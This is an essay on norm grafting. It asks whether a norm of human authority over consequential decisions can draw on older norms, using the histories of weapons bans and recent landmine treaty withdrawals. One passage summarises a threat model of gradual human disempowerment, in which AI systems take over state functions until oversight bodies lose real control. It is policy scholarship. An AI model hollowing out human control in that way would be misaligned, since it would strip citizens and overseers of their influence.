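# Attaching a norm of human authority to human dignity, the right to be heard and ministerial responsibility

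## What is norm grafting, and what would a human-authority norm say?

Norm grafting means attaching a new standard of conduct to one that people already accept. The term comes from Richard Price, a political scientist who studied the prohibitions on chemical weapons and landmines. The idea is that campaigners who want states or officials to behave differently will get further if they can present the change as something their audience already believes in.

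Some people now want a new norm that humans, rather than machines, should make decisions with serious consequences for people or public life, such as whether a claimant receives a disability benefit or whether a weapon fires. This norm has little history of its own, because until recently only humans could make such decisions. Its advocates therefore have reason to look for an older commitment to attach it to.

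### How norms spread

A norm is a shared standard of how members of a group ought to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink 1998) defines it as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition most scholars accept. The identity is the role in which a norm applies to someone, such as a doctor or a liberal state. The word "appropriate" distinguishes a norm from a habit, because breaking a norm brings disapproval.

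Norms can't be observed directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for the justifications people give because of them. For example, the United States felt obliged to explain why it had to keep using landmines in South Korea, which would have needed no explanation if a norm against landmines had not been forming. On this approach, a norm can exist even while powerful actors break it. The same test applies to the use of machines to make decisions. If an agency feels it must defend its use of software to refuse benefits, that is evidence of a norm against the practice, even if the software keeps refusing them.

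Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation. In emergence, norm entrepreneurs (people or organisations that work to win acceptance for a new norm) try to persuade a first group of states. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, did this after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross, and he and his colleagues had to convince commanders not to treat captured medical staff and supplies as spoils of war.

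In the cascade, adoption speeds up because states follow those that have already adopted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute this to a wish for legitimacy, pressure to conform and leaders' concern for how others see them. Diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by material sanctions, drive much of the adoption. By the internalisation stage, people take the norm for granted and no longer argue about it, as with women's right to vote. Professional training helps keep the norm in place.

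Finnemore and Sikkink say a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about one third of states have adopted it. Their main case is women's suffrage. The Seneca Falls Convention met in 1848, but only by 1930 had twenty states, roughly a third of those then in existence, given women the vote, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries that faced no domestic pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink also place the tipping point for the landmine ban at about 60 states, in May 1997.

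Finnemore and Sikkink offer the one-third threshold as a tentative hypothesis, and admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot predict when one will. The threshold also counts all states equally, though some states' support matters more. When France and Britain, both producers of landmines, came to support the ban in 1997, their support counted for more than that of a country that had never made or used a mine. Many norms never reach a critical mass. One example is the norm against alcohol, despite a powerful international campaign by many of the same people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

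Counting adoptions can also mislead, because a rule and the conduct under it can change separately. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, give the example of United Nations peacekeeping. Outside observers see marked changes over the years in what peacekeepers may do and how they use force, while peacekeepers often report continuity. The gap between rule and conduct could be wide for a norm about who decides. A hundred governments might sign a declaration that humans make the important decisions while their officials go on approving whatever the software produces.

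### Price's idea and an example

Grafting, in Price's sense, combines inheritance with deliberate persuasion. The inheritance comes from history, which has made some links between norms available and left others implausible. For example, states had condemned poison long before anyone used gas in war, so opponents of chemical weapons could invoke that older prohibition. Persuasion is still needed because somebody has to argue that the new thing is an instance of the old one.

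*How Ideas Spread* (Acharya, 2004), a study of how Southeast Asian governments received foreign norms, describes grafting as a tactic by which norm entrepreneurs associate a new norm with an older one in the same issue area. This definition largely leaves out inheritance. If grafting is purely a tactic, a campaigner can choose any norm that the audience respects, but if Price is right, history has already limited the choice.

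Opponents of the cutting of girls' genitals spoke for years of "female circumcision" and, by Finnemore and Sikkink's account, made little headway, because male circumcision is often a valued practice. The old name was in effect already a graft, and it harmed the campaign by associating the cutting with something respectable. Campaigners then replaced "circumcision" with "mutilation" and presented the practice as "violence against women". This connected the issue to the better-established body of human rights norms, and the campaign gained adherents. Both connections came from history, and the campaigners chose between them.

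According to NoFGM's *The Bamako Declaration* (2014), the Inter-African Committee, which works against harmful traditional practices, adopted the term "female genital mutilation" in 1990. The World Health Organization recommended it to the United Nations the following year, so the choice of word was not simply a Western one.

It is unclear how much the graft contributed. Finnemore and Sikkink show that the growth came after the renaming, but not that the renaming caused it. They also suggest that norms in general were spreading faster by the late twentieth century, partly because the United Nations offered more places to press a case. Suffrage took eighty years to emerge and another forty to cascade, whereas the norm on violence against women went from emergence to cascade in under twenty. Some of that speed was probably due to the period and would have helped a campaign under any name.

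The new name also had drawbacks. Conflict over the issue predates it. Carnegie Council's *Ending Female Genital Mutilation without Human Rights* (2000) recalls the UN women's conferences of 1980 and 1985, where North American and European feminists condemned the practice outright and saw African women as apologists for their cultures. Some Africans grew defensive in response. From the late 1990s a number of organisations moved towards the milder "cutting". EIGE, the European Union's gender equality agency, gives part of the reason, drawing on a 2008 statement by UN bodies. There was some evidence that the word "mutilation" alienated practising communities and perhaps slowed the change campaigners wanted. At its 2005 assembly in Bamako, the Inter-African Committee protested against attempts to dilute the term. Scholars have not settled the matter either. *National Politics as International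 Process*, a study of laws against the practice, notes that critics have called both "circumcision" and "mutilation" political, and uses "cutting" as a middle ground.

So a graft can succeed with one audience and fail with another, possibly the one whose conduct has to change. An advocate of human decisions would face a similar problem, since a connection that persuades legislators might not persuade the officials who process claims.

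### Framing and localisation

Grafting is easily confused with framing, which is the way campaigners name, interpret and dramatise an issue. Framing need not involve an older norm. In the example above, the switch from "circumcision" to "mutilation" is mostly framing, because it changes how a listener pictures the act, while the move to "violence against women" is grafting, because it places the act under a prohibition the listener already accepts. The two usually occur together, and a vivid word often makes the connection to the older norm easier to see.

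Localisation, in Acharya's sense, is when local actors actively rework a foreign idea until it fits their own beliefs and practices. He draws the concept from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that the region's early rulers sought out Indian political and religious ideas that raised their own standing, and pruned them to suit institutions such as kingship, which they wanted to strengthen rather than replace.

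His modern cases come from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which faced two imported proposals in the 1990s. One was for a multilateral security body and grew out of the European idea of "common security", which had become "cooperative security" in Asia-Pacific debates. After some argument, ASEAN set up formal security talks among its members and took the central role in a new institution for the wider region. The other proposal, "flexible engagement", would have loosened the rule that members do not interfere in each other's internal affairs. It led to only some weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that the outcomes differed because local actors could adapt the security idea to fit their existing norms and make those norms more attractive, but could not do the same with the proposal on interference.

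He also complains that outsiders usually do the grafting, and that accounts of it don't show how the older norm reshapes the new one. The complaint seems fair, and it bears on the choice of a host norm, meaning the established norm to which campaigners attach theirs. A host may change the new norm as well as lend it authority. For example, people who learn to oppose machine decisions on the ground that everyone deserves a hearing may come to care mainly about hearings, and lose interest in the many decisions made without one.

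### What the norm would say

Under the human-authority norm, humans, not machines, should take decisions with serious consequences for people or public life. The difficulty is that "take" can be read in two ways, with quite different requirements.

Suppose a woman claims a disability benefit. The agency's software reads her form and her medical records, applies the eligibility rules and refuses her. On the case-by-case reading, the agency has breached the norm even if the refusal is correct, because a human must decide each case. Software may sort the papers or suggest an answer, but an official has to look at her claim and be able to reach a different result. On the institutional reading, the refusal can stand as long as humans set the eligibility rules, can change them when they work badly, and answer for the results.

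An agency can meet the institutional reading of human authority and fail the case-by-case reading, or the reverse, so the first is not just a weaker form of the second. An official might carefully decide every claim under eligibility criteria that a machine wrote and nobody in the department has the power to amend. A human then decides each case, but no human controls the policy. In a fully automatic system whose rules parliament debated and a minister can change within a week, humans control the policy but don't decide individual cases. Token review fails both readings while appearing to comply, because a person signs off the machine's output without the time, information or power to change it.

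The case-by-case reading also requires more officials as the number of claims grows, while the institutional reading need not. But the case-by-case reading is easier to state and to check. Finnemore and Sikkink report an argument among norms scholars that clear and specific norms are more likely to be effective than ambiguous and complex ones, and "did a person decide this claim?" is a clearer question than "does anybody control this system?" Even the first question is harder to answer, though, when a person's review is only a token one.

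One reason to want such a norm is that people could lose their influence over the state without any machine seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states stay roughly in line with their citizens' interests because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can use their discretion or refuse an order. If AI takes over that work, the need disappears. The paper's possible remedies include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and cultural norms that favour human agency, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

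Not everyone accepts the scenario, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) offers what its subtitle calls a mechanism-based critique of such accounts. But unlike many reasons for human decisions, the worry about dependence grows as software improves, since a state with excellent machines needs its citizens less. The argument that software makes too many mistakes, for example, no longer holds once the software improves. The worry about dependence also raises some doubt about the institutional reading. Kulveit and colleagues fear that oversight boards and elected bodies could remain in place while losing real control over the systems beneath them, and a minister who can in theory change the rules may be in that position.

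The obvious candidates to host a norm of human authority are the established commitments to human dignity, the right to be heard and ministerial responsibility. Human dignity is the principle that every person has a worth which others, including the state, must respect. An advocate of the norm would say that letting a machine settle someone's fate treats them as less than a person. The right to be heard entitles people to put their case to the decision-maker before an adverse decision, and the advocate would question whether software can hear anyone. Ministerial responsibility is the constitutional convention that a minister answers to parliament for what the department does. The advocate would object that a minister cannot properly answer for a decision that nobody in the department took.

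## Did grafting make the bans on chemical weapons and landmines spread faster?

These commitments can help only if grafting works, and most of the evidence that it does comes from weapons bans. Opponents of chemical weapons and landmines, the two cases Price studied, could point to an older rule of war, and so could opponents of cluster munitions and blinding lasers. A treaty eventually followed in each case. But the four treaties took very different lengths of time, and several other things happening at the time might explain the quick ones.

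### Chemical weapons

States agreed not to poison each other's soldiers long before gas shells existed. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* traces the written rule back to a Franco-German treaty of 1675. In 1874, delegates from over a dozen European states drafted a declaration on the laws of war in Brussels. *Early Regulation of Chemical Weapons* records that it forbade "poison or poisoned weapons". No government ratified the declaration, but the 1899 Hague peace conference included the same prohibition in its rules on warfare.

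Price's *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) notes that the Hague delegates passed the article on poison without controversy or substantive discussion. By then nobody thought the rule needed a reason. One explanation Price cites for its origin is that rivals often killed medieval monarchs by poisoning their food or drink, so monarchs condemned the method out of self-interest.

The Hague conference dealt with gas in a separate declaration against shells that spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases", which the United States delegation rejected in 1899 and again at the second conference in 1907. If delegates had thought of gas as a kind of poison, the article on poison would have covered it and they would not have needed a declaration. This fits Price's conclusion that the poison taboo bolstered the ban on chemical weapons but did not generate it. Nobody had yet developed the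 weapon the delegates were discussing, which probably also made it easy to give up.

Older ideas of honour still seem to have helped. During the Crimean War the British rejected a proposal to use choking smoke from ships because they thought no honourable combatant could resort to it. By the time of the Hague conferences, a member of the American commission complained of the odium others attached to its position on gas shells. Such disapproval suggests that a norm was forming before the first gas attack.

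The Hague declaration didn't stop the German army from releasing gas at Ypres in April 1915, and the other major powers soon followed. But the declaration seems to have changed how people judged the weapon. As the American Legion (2013) recounts, people condemned other weapons when armies used them in particular ways, such as against civilians or the wounded, whereas any use of gas was controversial, even against enemy soldiers. The article largely attributes this to the declaration. On that account, much of the stigma came from an explicit ban that states had agreed in advance, and less from the ancient aversion to poison.

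The 1925 Geneva Protocol then prohibited chemical and biological methods of warfare. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons*, the Protocol descended directly from the Hague declaration and from the Versailles Treaty's restrictions on Germany. Most states that joined added a reservation that the Protocol would not bind them towards any power that violated it, so in effect they had promised only not to use gas first.

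The usual explanation for why the main powers did not use gas against each other in the Second World War is that each side feared retaliation. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot account for this restraint. Japan, for example, could do little to retaliate against American cities. By the end of the war against Japan, President Roosevelt, a firm opponent of gas, had died, and racist propaganda had made its use more acceptable to much of the American public. The United States still did not use gas. Price also reports that Germany gave chemical weapons a low priority partly because of international legal restraints.

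Price gives luck a considerable role. The circumstances that might have broken the taboo never arose, and the fact that nobody had used gas became, in later years, an argument against using it. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, someone observed that even Hitler had not done so, though nobody present knew why Germany had held back.

States agreed a comprehensive ban, covering production and possession as well as use, in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, 94 years after the Hague declaration. Of all the weapons campaigns, this one had the oldest and least disputed norm to draw on, yet it was by far the slowest. The norm did persist. The EU consortium notes that states broke the Geneva Protocol's ban on chemical weapons several times and that other states came together each time to renew their commitment, until the rule became part of customary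 law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

By singling out chemical weapons, the taboo has also helped to make "conventional" weapons seem normal, as Price acknowledged in a reply to critics on the blog Duck of Minerva (2013). He does not think that dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons, but he would still uphold the taboo. A norm against machine decisions could similarly make careless human decisions look respectable by comparison.

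### Landmines

The campaign against antipersonnel landmines started much later and moved much faster. Non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and five years later most of the world's states had signed a treaty.

The campaigners against landmines attached their cause to the protection of civilians, particularly the rule that armies must distinguish between civilians and soldiers. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, perhaps decades after the war has ended, and the victim is often a farmer or a child. But the rule doesn't lead straight to a ban, because it mostly governs how armies use weapons. Soldiers kill civilians with rifles too, and rifles are still lawful. A general could have replied that his own minefields were fenced and mapped, and that less careful armies were at fault.

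Campaigners answered that mines are indiscriminate by nature, because they go off no matter who triggers them, and no orders to the troops can change that. They also compared mines with chemical weapons, and this second graft made an absolute ban the natural demand, which civilian protection alone could not do. Gas was the established example of a weapon that was wrong to use at all, whoever the target and however careful the user. If mines were like gas, then better fences, or mines that switch themselves off after a few weeks, would not meet the objection.

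Officials in Canada, which became the leading government behind the treaty, worried that likening mines to chemical weapons would turn a humanitarian issue into a disarmament one. Disarmament has its own specialists and negotiating habits. Talks about arsenals tend to give most weight to the states that have them, while talks about injured civilians give weight to doctors, mine clearers and the injured themselves. The officials' worry is an example of Acharya's complaint that accounts of grafting overlook how the older norm affects the new one. The norm against chemical weapons best supported a total ban on mines, but linking mines to it might also have moved the negotiations to a place where a total ban was unlikely.

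Governments banned landmines through a new treaty after failing to agree on a ban in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that regulates particular weapons and takes decisions by consensus. Early in 1996 about 30 states supported a ban. That October Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa at the end of the following year to sign a treaty that did not yet exist, and in December 1997, 122 of them signed it. Roughly half of those began supporting the ban in the last seven months, after the tipping point that Finnemore and Sikkink identify.

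The landmine ban is the strongest evidence that grafting speeds up a norm, but opponents of gas also had an excellent existing norm to attach their ban to, and they needed most of a century. Grafting may have made both campaigns faster than they would otherwise have been, but something else must explain the difference in speed.

### Cluster munitions and blinding lasers

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which fail to go off and lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them. Campaigners called these weapons "de facto landmines". *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) gives this as an example of linking a practice to one that people already condemn. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) still says that cluster munitions contaminating Lebanese land effectively act as landmines. In May 2008,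 states meeting in Dublin adopted a convention banning cluster munitions.

The landmine ban was barely a decade old when campaigners grafted the ban on cluster munitions onto it, which suggests that a host norm need not be old. The case is weaker evidence about speed, because much else carried over from the landmine campaign. Human Rights Watch and other veterans of that campaign took part, and when talks in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed, supportive governments again negotiated elsewhere. We cannot tell from this case how much the comparison with landmines itself contributed.

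Blinding lasers are a better test, because the campaign against them had fewer other advantages. A laser that destroys a tank's sensors can also blind its crew. By Rosert and Sauer's account, the armed forces of roughly thirty countries took an interest in lasers from the mid-1960s onwards. At a diplomatic conference of the International Committee of the Red Cross in the 1970s, delegates classed lasers with other future weapons and thought them less urgent than napalm, which had already done terrible damage. Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986, this time treating lasers as a separate issue. The Red Cross committee took it up in 1989, and in 1995 states adopted a ban as a protocol to the CCW, before armies were using the weapons regularly.

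Supporters grafted the ban on blinding weapons onto the rule against causing unnecessary suffering, which had appeared next to the prohibition of poison in the Brussels declaration of 1874. Rosert and Sauer say that no other contemporary weapons ban rests on this rule. It protects soldiers, for whom the public has less sympathy than for children in minefields, and opponents could argue that blinding a man is kinder than killing him. Supporters answered that the injury was sudden, extremely painful and permanent, that no surgery or prosthesis could relieve it, and that it was likely to cause depression and isolation. They also appealed to the common fear of losing one's sight and pointed to the cost of supporting blinded veterans who could not work.

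The graft probably helped opponents of blinding lasers answer the "better than killing" argument, since unnecessary suffering is a recognised legal category and they didn't have to show that blindness is worse than death. But the rule against unnecessary suffering was just as available in the 1970s, when the issue made no progress. By the second attempt, lasers were much closer to being used on the battlefield, and their opponents no longer presented them as one item in a list of imaginary weapons.

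The ban also required the armed forces to give up little, because it covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. They can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable equipment.

### The withdrawals from the landmine treaty

Five states left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, the first to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2025). The treaty requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

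All five states border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines extensively in Ukraine, and all five gave their security as the reason for leaving. The Arms Control Association's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reports that Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave after the United States suggested it might put conditions on its commitment to defend NATO allies.

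Ukraine's case is more complicated because the treaty does not let a state leave during an armed conflict. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty while the war lasted. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not permit suspension and that Ukraine remains fully bound. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign for the ban and isn't a neutral judge, but several governments have also lodged objections. Meanwhile Ukraine has produced and used new mines, including 3D-printed mines and mines dropped by drones.

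The departing states plan to acquire landmines. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines from its own manufacturers, and that Finland plans to start making one million in 2028. Poland's order would equal about a quarter of the little over 55 million mines that treaty members have destroyed in total.

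Still, the treaty is far from collapse. It binds 162 states, 157 of which report having no stockpiles. Lebanon joined on 1 May 2026, during fighting on its own territory, after citing its security situation for years as a reason not to join. At least 22 member states expressed deep concern about the withdrawals. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the norm still exists, since the five governments gave notice and felt obliged to explain themselves. The more serious danger is the precedent they set. Simone Wisotzki, a German peace researcher quoted in Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026), fears that other members facing an extreme situation could also withdraw, which would weaken the legitimacy of the whole treaty.

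Neither graft gave the landmine ban much protection once mines looked useful again. Campaigners had tied the ban to the safety of civilians, but a government that expects an invasion can say that a mined border keeps its own civilians safe. The comparison with gas may even have made departure more likely, because it supported a ban without exceptions. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government that wanted mines on a single border had to leave the treaty. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which looked like a weakness, let states keep the option of retaliating with gas without leaving. This is speculative, since the five governments might have left a looser treaty too. But it suggests that the absolute demand that makes a graft persuasive can also make states more likely to abandon the resulting norm.

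Norms that campaigners have linked may also come under pressure together. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) notes that Lithuania has left the cluster munitions convention as well, and in March 2025 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, said that Poland was considering the same step. The most likely reason is that a state frightened of Russia wants both weapons. But if cluster munitions are bad because they are like landmines, a government that accepts landmines has one less reason to refuse cluster munitions.

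### Would the bans have spread as quickly without grafting?

Testing whether grafting sped up the bans would require comparing weapons whose opponents had a suitable established norm to graft onto with similar weapons whose opponents had none. The comparison would also have to include campaigns that failed, but the research mostly covers successes. Price studied two prohibitions that states adopted, and Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier campaigns against landmines and blinding lasers, both of which ended in bans. A researcher who looks only at successful campaigns will find grafting in all of them, but might well find it in the failures too, because almost anyone who opposes a weapon says that it is cruel or that it kills civilians.

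Campaigns against several weapons stalled. There is a strong case that incendiary weapons such as napalm cause unnecessary suffering, and campaigners had the image of burning Vietnamese children. Yet states have agreed only to restrict these weapons, and the Harvard clinic says that Russia has blocked discussion of the relevant CCW protocol despite widespread concern about its shortcomings. The same host norm, against unnecessary suffering, supported a total ban on blinding lasers, which had injured hardly anyone, but did not produce one for incendiary weapons, which had already burned a great many people.

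Depleted uranium is a dense metal that armies use in armour-piercing shells. It is chemically toxic and slightly radioactive, so the ban on poison would seem an obvious norm to graft a ban onto, but no negotiations have followed. Rosert and Sauer, drawing on research by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, associate this with neglect by Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which act as gatekeepers because other groups and governments pay attention to the issues they adopt. Rosert and Sauer note that this is only a correlation. Disputed evidence of harm may explain both the gatekeepers' neglect and the lack of a treaty.

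The gatekeepers supported action on small arms, and states started to negotiate, but the talks have concerned the trade in these weapons, not a ban. Although rifles and pistols kill far more people than mines do, a ban is difficult because every army and police force relies on them. It is also hard to argue that rifles are indiscriminate, because the person holding one can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

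These few failures were not chosen systematically, but they do show that an available host is not enough. They also suggest that military value is the most serious rival explanation. Price quotes the legal writer M. W. Royse, who claimed in 1928 that, roughly, the more effective a weapon is, the less states restrict it. States have not prohibited small arms, which armies need most, but they have banned lasers designed to blind, which armies could easily do without. The landmine treaty also fits Royse's claim. Most of its early supporters could manage without mines, and the first members to leave were those that had come to think they needed them. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* lists China, India, Russia and the United States among the states still outside the treaty. Chemical weapons are the main difficulty for Royse's claim. Price treats the taboo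 on them as evidence against the view that states only ban useless weapons, and the fact that the United States did not use gas against Japan supports him.

The end of the Cold War might explain the timing. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the laser protocol and the landmine treaty all date from between 1993 and 1997, when the great powers were unusually willing to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1989 to refrain from dangerous military activities, including the use of blinding lasers. The Harvard clinic counters that states adopted the cluster munitions convention in the wake of the wars that followed September 11, and a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, while the nuclear powers were deadlocked elsewhere. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty, so it is weak evidence that a ban can, in a tense period, win over the states that matter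 most.

Images of victims surely helped the landmine campaign. It had amputees who could speak for themselves and, in January 1997, photographs of Diana, Princess of Wales, walking through an Angolan minefield. But images of napalm victims were just as powerful, and the campaign against blinding lasers had almost no victims to show.

The choice of forum explains the pace of the landmine ban more directly than grafting does. Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single government can hold up all the others. The separate negotiations on landmines and cluster munitions brought together governments that already wanted a treaty, included regional conferences where others could learn about the issue, and allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The forum can't be the whole explanation, since the laser ban came from inside the CCW. But it is easy to see how a change of voting rule would turn years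 into months, and there is no comparably clear account of how a comparison with poison gas would do so.

Norm change has also sped up in general, which probably explains some of the difference between 94 years for chemical weapons and a few years for landmines. A diplomat in 1899 had neither the United Nations nor an international network of campaigners to help.

Grafting probably still shaped what landmine campaigners asked for, because civilian protection alone could have led to rules about careful use rather than a ban. It may also have saved time, since governments did not have to debate from scratch whether a weapon could be wrong in itself. To establish this, historians would need records of officials who changed their position because of the comparison. Canada's reaction shows that its officials took the comparison seriously, but saw it as a risk.

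The cases support a weaker claim than "grafting makes norms spread faster". The weapons bans that succeeded were grafted onto an older norm, and this host norm seems to affect how strict a ban is and what people object to when someone breaks it. But the ban with the oldest host spread most slowly, and the fastest bans had several other advantages. For the human-authority norm, the comparison with small arms is discouraging because governments already find automated decisions useful. Whatever host the norm's advocates choose, they will be asking governments to give up much more than a laser nobody had yet deployed.

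## What makes an established norm a strong host?

Governments would lose a good deal by giving up automated decisions, so advocates of the human-authority norm need a host that gives officials a strong reason to bear the cost. Scholars have mostly asked which new norms succeed, and have said less about which old norms make good hosts. Still, their work suggests several things to look for:

- Do most governments and citizens accept the host, and have they written it into law?
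- Does the reason behind the host call for a human decision, or just for a good one?
- Would that reason still apply if machines decided better than people?
- Is a breach easy to see?
- Does a court, a parliament or a campaign already enforce the host?

The questions about acceptance, breaches and enforcement would apply to attaching any new norm to an established one. The two questions about reasons matter especially here, because the software to which advocates object keeps improving.

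### Acceptance and age

In *Which norms matter?* (1997), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro judges a norm's strength by its specificity, durability and concordance. Specificity is how well people understand what the norm requires. Durability is how long it has lasted and how well it has survived challenges, and concordance is how widely governments endorse it in treaties and diplomacy. If a host has high durability and concordance, its advocates don't have to argue for it.

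Thomas Franck argues in *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* that states obey rules nobody can force on them because they see those rules as legitimate, meaning they believe the rules came from the right process and that officials apply them in the right way. Legitimacy comes partly from what he calls symbolic validation, which includes pedigree, the signs that a rule has deep and respectable roots. The human-authority norm has no pedigree, but attaching it to an old norm would give it one. Legitimacy also depends on coherence. A law that required a human to decide housing claims but let software decide disability claims, with no reason for the difference, would look arbitrary and probably command less respect.

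Writing the host norm into law helps more directly. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that lawyers explicitly judge a new claim by how well it fits existing rules and precedents. A judge therefore has to answer an argument based on a codified host norm, while a politician can ignore it.

Wide acceptance of a norm is, on its own, a weaker predictor of compliance than one might expect. Legro compared the rules on submarine warfare, the bombing of civilians and poison gas in the Second World War. The rules protecting merchant ships from submarines were among the best established, yet navies soon broke them, while the main powers kept to the less settled rule against gas. He concludes that the culture of each military organisation explained more than the strength of the norm. The same could easily be true of a benefits agency, where officials may treat even an old and respected duty as paperwork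 if managers reward them for clearing the backlog.

An opponent may also cite a widely accepted norm. Finnemore and Sikkink report that the sociologists John Boli and George Thomas see world culture as resting on five principles, including individualism and rational progress. An advocate of human decisions can appeal to individualism, since each claimant has her own circumstances. But a minister who replaces slow and inconsistent clerks with accurate software can appeal to rational progress, which is just as well established.

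### Whether the host calls for a human

According to Finnemore and Sikkink's summary, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, who study cross-border campaigns, argue that two kinds of norm spread particularly well across cultures. One kind protects vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, especially where a short causal chain links the act to the injury. The other secures legal equality of opportunity.

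Finnemore and Sikkink use this claim to explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while the campaign against alcohol did not. Suffrage was a matter of legal equality and the violence of slave owners had obvious victims, but drinkers mostly seemed to harm themselves. Norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and secondhand smoke, which harm people who have not chosen to drink or smoke.

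This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to fit to the facts afterwards. Temperance campaigners also spoke of beaten wives and hungry children, so a lot depends on which victims an audience notices. Price rejects the idea that the cruelty of gas explains the ban on it. Infant male circumcision also fits the explanation poorly. Charli Carpenter notes on the blog Duck of Minerva that nearly three million baby boys a year undergo it, often without anaesthetic. The victims are innocent and the causal chain is very short, but leading human rights organisations have paid the issue little attention.

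If Keck and Sikkink are right, bodily harm and equality would be attractive hosts, but neither calls for a human to decide benefit claims. If software wrongly refuses a woman's disability claim and she falls ill because she can't heat her home, the causal chain is long, and it would be just as long if an official had refused her. Preventing harm gives her a reason to want the right decision, whoever makes it. An official who treats two identical claims differently violates equality, while software that applies one rule to both does not. Biased software also violates equality, but making it unbiased would be enough to fix that.

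A good way to apply this test is to ask what would remedy a breach of the host norm. If a better machine would, the norm gives a reason to object to bad decisions but no particular reason to prefer human ones.

### Arguments that expire

An expiring argument is a reason for human decisions that stops applying once machines perform well enough. The entitlement to an accurate decision gives only this kind of reason, although it looks like an excellent host because hardly anyone opposes accuracy and appeal tribunals already correct mistakes.

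In an invented example, an agency decides 50,000 claims a year. Its officials wrongly refuse 8 claims in every 100, and the available software would wrongly refuse 12. Switching would raise wrongful refusals from 4,000 to 6,000 a year, so an advocate can argue that claimants' entitlement to accuracy requires officials to decide. Two years later the agency finds a system that wrongly refuses only 5 in 100, or 2,500 a year. Keeping the officials would now deprive 1,500 more people a year of money they were owed. The advocate has spent two years persuading people that accuracy is what matters, so the agency can now use her argument to replace the officials.

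She might propose that officials check the system's decisions. Suppose that in every 100 claims, an official reverses two of the system's five wrongful refusals but wrongly refuses one claimant the system had accepted. That leaves four wrongful refusals, fewer than either the official or the system makes alone. Accuracy is then a reason for human review, although the official now corrects decisions more than makes them. But if a later system wrongly refuses only 1 in 100, an official who still adds one mistake can at best leave the total unchanged.

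This mainly undermines the case-by-case reading of the norm. We can call a refusal wrong only if somebody has already decided who is eligible, and error rates cannot show who should make that decision. Accuracy is therefore compatible with the institutional reading, on which humans set the rules, but gives it little support, because a claimant can receive a perfectly accurate decision under rules that no human chose.

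Some common objections that don't mention accuracy, such as "software can't explain its decisions" and "software can't cope with unusual cases", would also lose their force if engineers removed the limitations they describe, which might happen. One can test any objection by imagining a machine without the limitation and asking whether it would still be wrong to let it decide. Landmine campaigners faced a version of this problem when their objections had to address mines that switch themselves off, and campaigners against autonomous weapons face it whenever they rely on targeting errors.

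An argument for a norm may be worth making even if it will later lose its force. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that repeated behaviour can become habit, and the Hague delegates approved the ban on poison without anyone needing to defend it. A rule that an official decides each claim might last in the same way after the original reason for it had gone. But nobody had much to gain from reopening the question of poison, whereas each improvement in software gives a finance ministry another reason to reopen the question of who decides claims.

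### Seeing a breach

Franck calls a text's ability to convey a clear message its determinacy. He compares two treaty definitions of the continental shelf, the area of seabed over which a coastal state has rights. The 1958 convention set the limit at a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, as far as the water's depth allowed the state to exploit the seabed's resources. The 1982 convention used distances from the coast, the thickness of sedimentary rock and a fixed outer limit. The later definition is much more complicated, but Franck considers it far more determinate, and a state can't easily interpret such a rule to suit itself.

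Another weakness of the 1958 definition was that the boundary could move outwards as drilling technology improved. A rule that humans must decide "where software is not yet reliable" would have the same defect, because officials could hand over more decisions each year without ever breaking it.

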